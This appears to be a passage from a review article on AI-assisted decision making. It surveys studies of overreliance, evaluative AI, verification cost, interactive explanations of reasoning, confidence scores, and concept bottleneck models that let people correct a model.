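| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Evaluative AI had the worst average, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance, especially as each person made only four estimates. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides every time. Participants without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics when describing how they had decided, compared with 1.6 for those with evaluative AI. Kornowicz suggests that people had handed some of their thinking to the AI, as they did with the other kinds of AI support.

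This was a hard test for evaluative AI because the question had only two possible answers. Evidence for an income above the median is evidence against one below it, so the software could not point out a third option that people had overlooked. Four quick guesses about strangers, even with the bonus, are also much less consequential than the decisions Miller had in mind.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured how much evidence people required before saying that a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of the 290 participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Two other groups saw a recommendation with either an explanation or a way to explore alternatives.

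Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence for all options took no extra time.

Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose one person reports 50% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones, while another reports 74% of the real themes and 26% of the false ones. They are about equally good at telling the two kinds apart, but the first person has a cautious threshold of 0.64 and the second has a neutral threshold of 0.

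The three groups that saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI. The group that used AI without recommendations had a threshold 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers call the larger shift a "hidden bias" because it doesn't show up in accuracy scores.

It is less clear whether the shift did harm. Without AI, people's threshold was about 1.16, which is very cautious, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. A lower threshold leads to more false accusations when people identify suspects, but it could lead to fewer missed tumours when they read scans. The stronger reason for concern is that the interface changed people's threshold without their choosing to.

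### Evidence from skin images

Weight of evidence is easy to display for houses, which have named features, but harder to display for photographs, whose pixels have no names. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a tool that first detects larger visual concepts, such as irregular streaks.

The user uploads a magnified image of a skin lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The software marks where it found each concept, displays five training images with the same concept, and shows how strongly the concept counts for or against the selected diagnosis. The user can select another diagnosis and compare the evidence. In one version, the model looks for 12 concepts that people have labelled. In the other, it finds its own concepts and numbers them, so the user has to work out from the examples what "Feature 3" means.

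Le and colleagues tested the models on 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis. With the most accurate of three neural networks, the original model scored 80.3 out of 100 on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases. The version with its own concepts scored 80.6 and the version with labelled concepts scored 79.5, so presenting evidence this way reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. About seven concepts were enough to match the original network, which uses 2,048 features in its final layer. These results do not show whether the tool improves a doctor's diagnoses.

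The group later extended its house-price work to skin cancer and called the findings in both areas promising. The supplement *Domain 2* describes a study in which participants diagnosed skin images with both kinds of support, rated which was better, and discussed their reasoning in an interview. The ratings and interviews can show what people dislike about a design, but they are weaker evidence about which design leads to better diagnoses.

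Such a display can reveal problems with the evidence. Two of the seven concepts in that study were called "irregular pigmentation" and a third was "dark irregular pigmentation", so adding their weights may count much the same evidence more than once. Another concept was "lines (hair)". A dermatologist who saw that hair counted toward melanoma could discount it, and would also have reason to worry about the model.

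### Hidden recommendations and long lists

A person who sees evidence for every option can often work out the model's recommendation by finding the option with the most positive evidence. In the house-price experiment, this implied recommendation seems to have influenced people less than a stated one, since they agreed with the model's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% when the recommendation was stated.

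*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking the options openly. The method represents evidence and options as a network in which each item can support or attack others. In a simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preference and leave the decision to the doctor, but a doctor in a hurry could easily treat the top option as the answer. The ranking is still useful because it shows the tie, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

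The network can also represent links between pieces of evidence, which simply adding weights does not capture. However, somebody has to build it correctly, which Yin and colleagues consider a major bottleneck. Their paper sets out a research agenda and includes no experiment with users.

Showing evidence for every option can also overload people. Three price ranges and six features produce 18 weights, while seven diagnoses and seven concepts produce 49. Participants who used the skin-cancer interface did not have to view them all, according to the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*. This saves effort but lets people look only at the diagnosis they already favour.

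Miller suggests having the software narrow the list, and his sketch of a skin-cancer tool highlights three of the seven diagnoses. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that narrows the list with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. If the designer asks for 90% coverage, the list should contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of patients, as long as new patients resemble past ones. The list may have one diagnosis in an easy case and several in a hard one.

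A list with only one diagnosis is effectively a recommendation, and the lists will omit the right diagnosis for about one patient in ten. Those patients may disproportionately have rare diseases, because the 90% is an average over all patients. Zheng and colleagues let users add a missing diagnosis, but users have to think of it themselves. They have not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

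Another of Miller's suggestions would give people less to read. The software displays nothing until the person has chosen an answer, then shows the most likely alternatives if the model rates that answer as very unlikely. This resembles what Rudolph's best trainees did, since people commit to an idea and then see reasons to doubt it. It would not help when the person and the model make the same mistake.

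### Evidence the person can inspect

More seriously, the evidence usually comes from the model itself, which may be wrong. For example, an evaluative tool built on the corrupted census data in Kaur and colleagues' study would list "age 38" as evidence for a high income. Any evidence it showed against a high income would come from the same corrupted data.

Designers can look for evidence in published studies. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself (2025)* describes research in which a language model searched the biomedical literature for evidence for and against an AI's suggestions. The language model can still select or summarise studies badly, but a doctor can check its work by reading them. In their decision-support framework, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues have a language model write both sides itself. This gives less protection, because the model can write a fluent argument for a wrong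 option as easily as for a right one.

Software can also direct people to the original material and let them judge it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition with confidence until a child is between one and two years old, and they describe their judgment partly as a gut feeling.

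The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but the clinicians could not say what they needed when asked. The team therefore tried the tool on nine infants, showing its prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

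The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about another infant. One replayed a ten-second clip and pointed at the screen until the other two saw what she meant. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the stretches with the highest risk.

When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, the graph led the clinicians to the end of the video, where they noticed a clenched fist, which they knew can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one said. She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to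 monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI, although the tool differs from Miller's proposal in giving a risk score instead of listing evidence for and against several diagnoses. Like Miller's proposal, it lets clinicians test what they are shown against their own expertise. They can see the infant's movements themselves, so they do not have to rely on the model's explanation of the score.

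The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and it did not measure diagnostic accuracy or overreliance. It is encouraging that the clinicians were willing to look again, but this does not show that they would correctly resolve disagreements with the model. The graph helps more with false alarms than with missed signs. If the model overlooks an abnormal movement, the predicted risk stays low at that point in the video, and the clinicians have no prompt to replay it.

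## Explanations that can be checked, and confidence scores

When the Norwegian clinicians doubted a risk score, they could replay a few seconds of video and look at the infant's movements. Most explanations can't be checked that quickly, and a doctor with a SHAP chart still has to work out the diagnosis. Verification cost is the effort a person needs to check whether an answer or explanation is right, and it may largely determine whether an explanation reduces overreliance.

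### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of a choice. A person who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort each option takes against what they gain by being right, often without noticing that they do so. They describe this in words, but a simple version fits on one line. If checking catches every error, it pays when

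effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of an error

Suppose the AI errs in 20% of cases and each error does 10 units of harm. Accepting every answer then does 2 units of harm per case on average, so full checking is worth at most 2 units of effort. It makes sense to accept the answer if checking takes 3 units, but to check it if an explanation cuts the effort to 1 unit.

In practice, checking is usually worth less than this. A check that catches only half the errors is worth at most 1 unit. A person who finds an error also has to solve the task. If that takes 4 units, each error caught saves only 6 units, and checking is worth at most 1.2.

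Better models also make checking less worthwhile. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, full checking is worth at most half a unit, so people will sensibly check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The person checking may also not be the one harmed by mistakes. When a doctor checks the AI's output, the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error, so a doctor who considers only the consequences for themselves will check too little.

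### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the route.

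| Study | What the researchers changed | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (340 people) | The size of the maze, and whether people saw the route | The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no measurable difference in easy or medium ones |
| 2 (340 people, half of them from study 1) | Whether the route was highlighted or written out ("left, up, right...") | People over-relied more with written directions, in both medium and hard mazes |
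| 3 (286 people, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2) | How obvious the AI's mistake was, in hard mazes | Overreliance fell to 0% when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 (114 people) | The bonus for each correct hard maze, 1 cent or 50 cents | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 (76 people) | The difficulty of the maze or the form of the route, to see how much pay people would give up for it | People gave up more pay for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than a written one |

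The second study is the best evidence that the effort needed to check an explanation affects over-reliance. Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted route, but they are much more tedious to follow. In an exploratory comparison, people who got written directions over-relied about as much as people who got no explanation.

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less and see the route as well. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment to approach the amount at which the person would value both options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The stakes were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

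The researchers had expected the route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but it did not. They suggest that those mazes were too easy. That may be right, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance how hard a task has to be for the route to help.

The 0% in the third study comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong answers. It also depends on software that can tell when a route has crossed a wall, and such software could withhold the wrong answer instead. The more ordinary highlighted routes were also unusually helpful because they always exposed the AI's mistakes. The researchers chose these "perfect" explanations deliberately and say that real systems do not provide them.

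Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to reinterpret earlier experiments. Cognitive forcing may work by increasing the effort of accepting an answer. Explanations may have failed to help with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews because the reviews were easy to judge unaided, and with the law-school questions because the arguments were hard to check. These readings are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them already knowing the results.

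### Which answers an explanation can verify

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. It compares this with problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze can mean trying many dead ends, but checking a drawn route takes only as long as following it.

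Fok and Weld classified 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the pair did not outperform both members. In the other three, the pair outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public.

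The same kind of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

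For many tasks in this field, no explanation could verify the model's answer. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will be re-arrested next year. At most, an explanation can expose a serious flaw in how the model reached its answer. It might show that a lung-cancer classifier relied on a mark outside the lung. The doctor would then have good reason to distrust the classifier, but its answer might still be correct, and the doctor would have to make the diagnosis from scratch.

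An explanation can also allow readers to verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. If there are three exits, a route to one of them proves very little about which is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would help, though the reader would have to trust that no shorter ones exist.

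The reader also has to know enough to recognise a right answer. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but a close-up of a mole that lets a dermatologist confirm or reject a diagnosis may mean nothing to the patient.

When people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI raises their accuracy slightly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise sorts the image alone, which gives an accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. If the person always accepted the AI's answer, accuracy would be 10%.

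Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. For example, a person can check that a route leads out of a maze even if the AI found the exit in some other way. The weights of a large linear model, by contrast, describe exactly how it works, but there are far too many of them for anyone to use in checking an answer. Someone debugging or auditing the model does need a faithful explanation.

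They also object to judging reliance only by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even in the rare case when it is wrong. The inequality above leads to the same conclusion. Some of what researchers count as overreliance in experiments may therefore be a reasonable decision not to check, particularly when only a few cents are at stake.

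### Step-by-step solutions in interactive form

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, which can produce a long block of text where a single bad step is easy to miss. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether presenting the reasoning differently makes it easier to check.

The researchers built three interactive formats. One shows the text a step at a time, another writes the steps as lines of simple code, and the third draws them as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next. All three keep the original problem in view, summarise its key facts and give each quantity its own colour. They had 125 undergraduates each review ten solutions to school maths problems in one of the formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, and students had to say whether each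 solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Right verdicts | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the three interactive formats could be due to chance, as could the differences in time between any two formats.

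The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look because nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Finding the wrong step is a better test, since general suspicion of the AI doesn't help much with it, and the diagram's lead over ordinary text was largest on this measure. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the formats also make people reject good answers.

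Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which suggests a copying error, although they give separate figures for the comparisons between formats. The formats also combined several features, so the experiment cannot show whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step display helped most.

### Visualised reasoning traces

Some models write a long reasoning trace before giving an answer, and checking that trace can take more effort than solving the problem. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller et al., 2025) describes a tool that makes these traces easier to navigate. The tool splits a trace into numbered steps. A second language model then groups the steps into phases, such as defining the problem, reaching a first solution and verifying it. It also writes a short summary of each phase. Users can view the phases as blocks or on a timeline,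 and click through to the original text.

Eighteen people each used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text, with a different problem each time. They summarized the model's strategy better with either visual version than with plain text (a median of 1.5 compared with 1, on a scale from 0 to 2), and they found the work easier. One participant described the plain text as "a book without chapters." When asked how much of the trace the model had spent on verification, people were typically off by about 15 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the tool, but the tool displayed the answer.

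The tool did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. With plain text, 17 of the 18 judged correctly, as did 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The tool did not make them significantly faster either. One problem asked how many clips someone sold in total if they sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Working that out is quicker than reading any account of how a model did it, so an explanation could save little checking effort.

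The tool might help more with problems that people cannot solve in their heads, but people would then also depend more on its summaries. A reader who trusts them is relying on a second model's account of the first model's reasoning trace, which may not reflect how the first model reached its answer. Felder and colleagues link every summary to the original steps so that readers willing to make the effort can check it.

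### Evidence in the same window

Readers can check a factual claim against its source. AI search tools often provide links, but earlier studies cited in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people clicked on sources only about 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the tool instead.

In one study, 208 people each assessed eight claims online, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

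Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed these rates. This is better than in many earlier experiments, where written reasons made people accept more wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to the evidence may make flaws easier to notice.

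However, everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. Choosing "Do more research" is also easier than saying the AI was wrong, and a cautious person might choose it even when the AI's verdict seems right.

The explanations may also have discouraged checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Less checking did no measurable harm in this study, where the explanations described the documents reasonably well, but it could if a model quoted the documents selectively.

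In early trials without a time limit, participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI altogether. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. The early trials suggest that when documents are short, the software may help most by finding them. The reader still has to judge whether they are reliable. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated the mere presence of statistics as a sign of credibility.

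### What a confidence score can tell people

A confidence score can show which answers most need checking, but it does not help anyone check them. For this to work, the model should be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Suppose the lung classifier, which classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly, is calibrated and gives two levels of confidence. An error again counts as a loss of 10 units.

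| Confidence | Patients | Right answers | Wrong answers | Most that checking each answer is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.5 units |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 3 units |

If a full check takes 2.5 units of effort, a doctor who knows only that the classifier is 80% accurate has no reason to check any patient, because a check is worth at most 2 units. With the confidence scores, the doctor has reason to check the 60 doubtful patients, which catches 18 of the 20 errors but misses the two made with high confidence.

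Confidence scores can be calibrated and still not be useful to a doctor. If a classifier is right for 80% of patients and reports 80% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use its scores to decide which patients to check. If it reported 95% for everyone, it would be overconfident, and the doctor would expect only a quarter of its actual errors and undervalue checking by the same factor.

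People respond to these scores even when the scores carry no information. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI was equally accurate whether its certainty was high or low, but participants used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They had little way of knowing this, since most people would expect a certainty score to reflect accuracy.

This way of using confidence scores seems to conflict with Khanna and colleagues' proposal to show explanations only when the AI is most confident, but the two involve explanations with different effects. The explanations shown to the medical students mostly made them follow the AI, which is safest when the AI is probably right. An explanation that makes an answer easier to check would be most useful when the AI is probably wrong.

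### Explanations compared with probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of help in three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map.

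Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but didn't raise their confidence, which was 3.66 on a five-point scale before the answer and 3.61 after it. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, to 3.81, without improving their accuracy, which was 49%.

The second experiment used similar puzzles, and the third used law-school admission questions. Both had 20 students per group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked the right one.

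| Task and type of help | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
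| Law-school questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw a probability for each possible answer recovered from the AI's errors more than twice as often as those who read an explanation. But neither recovery (p = 0.055) nor overall accuracy differed significantly across the four groups with AI help. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the two groups may not have faced equally convincing mistakes.

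According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers claimed in the first version of their paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence and reliance. In the August 2026 revision, they dropped that claim and concluded that no single strategy works best for every task.

In the law-school study, students who read the AI-written explanations were the most accurate group and the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They were also the most likely to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

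On law-school questions, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 helped people much more than the expert-written ones from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment. This is a problem for a strict reading of Fok and Weld, who classed arguments about such questions as explanations that do not let people verify an answer. Whether people can do so may therefore depend on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task.

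Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to compare with a written question than with a visual pattern. If the AI's explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with causation, the student can reread the passage to check. With a visual pattern, the student has to translate the verbal account back into shapes, which takes more effort. The model's probabilities were often spread across several answers on the visual puzzles, but on the law-school questions it frequently assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

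Both suggestions fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them easily and that scores help when they distinguish strong answers from weak ones. But the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities changed at once, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. A direct test would give people calibrated and uncalibrated scores for the same answers.

### Acting on low confidence

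People do not always make good use of an informative score. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a simple rule, rather than the students, had decided when to follow the AI. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the second-highest and kept the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with the students' 60.5%. This suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that the students missed, but the researchers calculated the result afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs testing on new people.

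People's confidence in their own answers also affects how often they defer to the AI. In the first experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students switched to its answer 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. Switching less when confident helps only if people are more often right when they feel sure, so a well-calibrated AI may be of limited use to a badly calibrated person.

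When several AIs answer the same question, people may treat their agreement as a confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AIs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs tend to make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

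A low confidence score can also warn people without giving them a way to act on the warning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The warning was useful, since the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. On those 76, people needed a way to tell that the model's first choice, which they were inclined to follow, was wrong, and a list of two answers did not provide one.

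## Letting people correct and override the model

A person who finds a mistake in an AI's answer can always reject the answer, but then they have to do the task alone, and the model will make the same mistake next time. Some tools let people act on what an explanation shows, and they differ in how far into the model's inner workings a person can make changes.

| Action | Example | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
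| Reject the answer | The doctor ignores the classifier's "cancer" | This decision |
| Adjust the prediction | The doctor lowers the probability from 70% to 60% | This decision |
| Correct a concept | The doctor marks the shadow as calcified, and the software recalculates | This prediction |
| Edit the model | A team of doctors flattens the curve for age | Every later prediction |
| Contest the decision | The patient says the smoking history on file is wrong | This decision, and sometimes the model |

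### Adjusting a prediction

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

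A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. Among people who could adjust the forecasts, willingness to use the model barely depended on how much they could adjust them. A change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, and people with that limit changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

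People who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model, which forecast more accurately than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse. In a third experiment, people who could move each forecast by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change the forecasts freely, and their later forecasts were more accurate.

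Letting people adjust a model's forecast only slightly can therefore get them to use a good model, but it does little to support their judgment, because a designer could win more acceptance by adding a nearly useless slider. The limit matters most when the person knows something important that the model doesn't. If a student took the test with a high fever, for example, the right forecast might be 40 percentiles lower than the model's, and a small limit would rule out that correction.

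People can also have more control than they feel they have, as happened in the house-price experiment when participants could choose which evidence to see.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model lets people say more precisely what they disagree with. It makes a prediction in two stages. The first stage, *g*, turns the input *x* into scores for named concepts, such as whether a shadow has an irregular edge. The second stage, *f*, turns those scores into an answer:

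answer = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Because *f* receives only the concept scores, a user can replace a wrong score and have *f* recalculate the answer. Suppose that for the lung scan *f* is

log odds of cancer = −1 + 2 × (irregular edge) + 1.5 × (large) − 2.5 × (calcified)

where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first stage detects an irregular edge and neither of the other concepts, so the log odds are 1 and the probability of cancer is 73%. The doctor then notices calcium deposits that the software missed, which are more typical of an old scar, and sets "calcified" to 1. The log odds fall to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. The doctor only had to correct a fact about the scan and did not have to estimate the probability.

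*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best versions were slightly more accurate than a standard network on the X-rays and slightly less accurate on the birds (an error rate of 19.9% compared with 17.5%). Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

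The researchers' software, not a person, made these corrections by looking up the right values in the dataset, simulating a user who never misjudges a concept. For the birds, the corrections also revealed information about the species the model had to identify, because the dataset listed the same attributes for every bird of a species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic.

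A more recent test has a similar problem. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption of the image instead of a list of scores. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the kinds of image the model most often got wrong. But the software took that concept from the description of the correct class, and a user who already knew the correct class would not need the model.

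### Which concepts to ask about

People don't have time to check 112 concepts for every image. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check, and considers choosing them by how much a change would affect the answer. Suppose the doctor orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer exceeds 50%. Changing "large" from 0 to 1 would raise the probability from 73% to 92% without changing the decision, while changing "calcified" would reverse the decision. The doctor should therefore check for calcium first, unless the software is far more likely to be wrong about the size.

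Software can also save effort by letting one correction update related concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that learn which concepts tend to occur together. If calcified shadows usually have smooth edges, marking a shadow as calcified would also lower the score for an irregular edge. The interface would need to show this second change clearly, because the doctor may have looked at the edge and agreed that it was irregular.

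### Concepts that carry other information

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the software gives "calcified" a score of 0.2 for ordinary scans without calcium and 0.3 for similar scans from a specialist cancer clinic. The doctor sees "not calcified" in both cases, but *f*'s prediction can depend on the difference, which reflects where the scan came from. If the doctor confirms that there is no calcium and sets the score to 0, that information is lost, and the prediction may change even though the doctor agreed with the label.

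Correcting concepts can therefore make a model worse. Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its errors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that correcting several concepts could increase errors, and attributed this to leaked information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. For example, a "striped chest" score might depend on something other than the chest.

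*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two remedies for leakage: training the two stages separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. These can make the model less accurate. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the model had an error rate of 24.0% before any correction when its stages were trained separately, and 19.9% when they were trained together. If the list of concepts leaves out something useful, leakage lets the model use it anyway, so a designer may have to choose between a model that is more accurate without corrections and one that responds properly to them.

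### Experiments in which people made the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology ten skin images each and a model that classified 70% of them correctly. The doctors could move a slider for each concept and watch the prediction update. Seven doctors used the sliders, making 93 adjustments, 14 of which changed the model's prediction. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time.

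The changes often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave the concepts different weights than the doctors did. In the lung example, if *f* gave calcium a weight of −0.1, correctly marking the shadow as calcified would have little effect, and the doctor would still get the wrong answer.

The same researchers had 104 people play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Players agreed with the model 87% of the time when they had used the sliders and 77% when they had not, but using the sliders did not significantly improve their play. Experimenting with the sliders may have made players trust the model too much, although they may have used the sliders in situations where they were more likely to agree anyway.

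*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 705 people in total. One task was to spot fraudulent emails using six concepts such as "time pressure". The other was to tell two species of sparrow apart using six visible features. Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight of them.

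| Help from the AI | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

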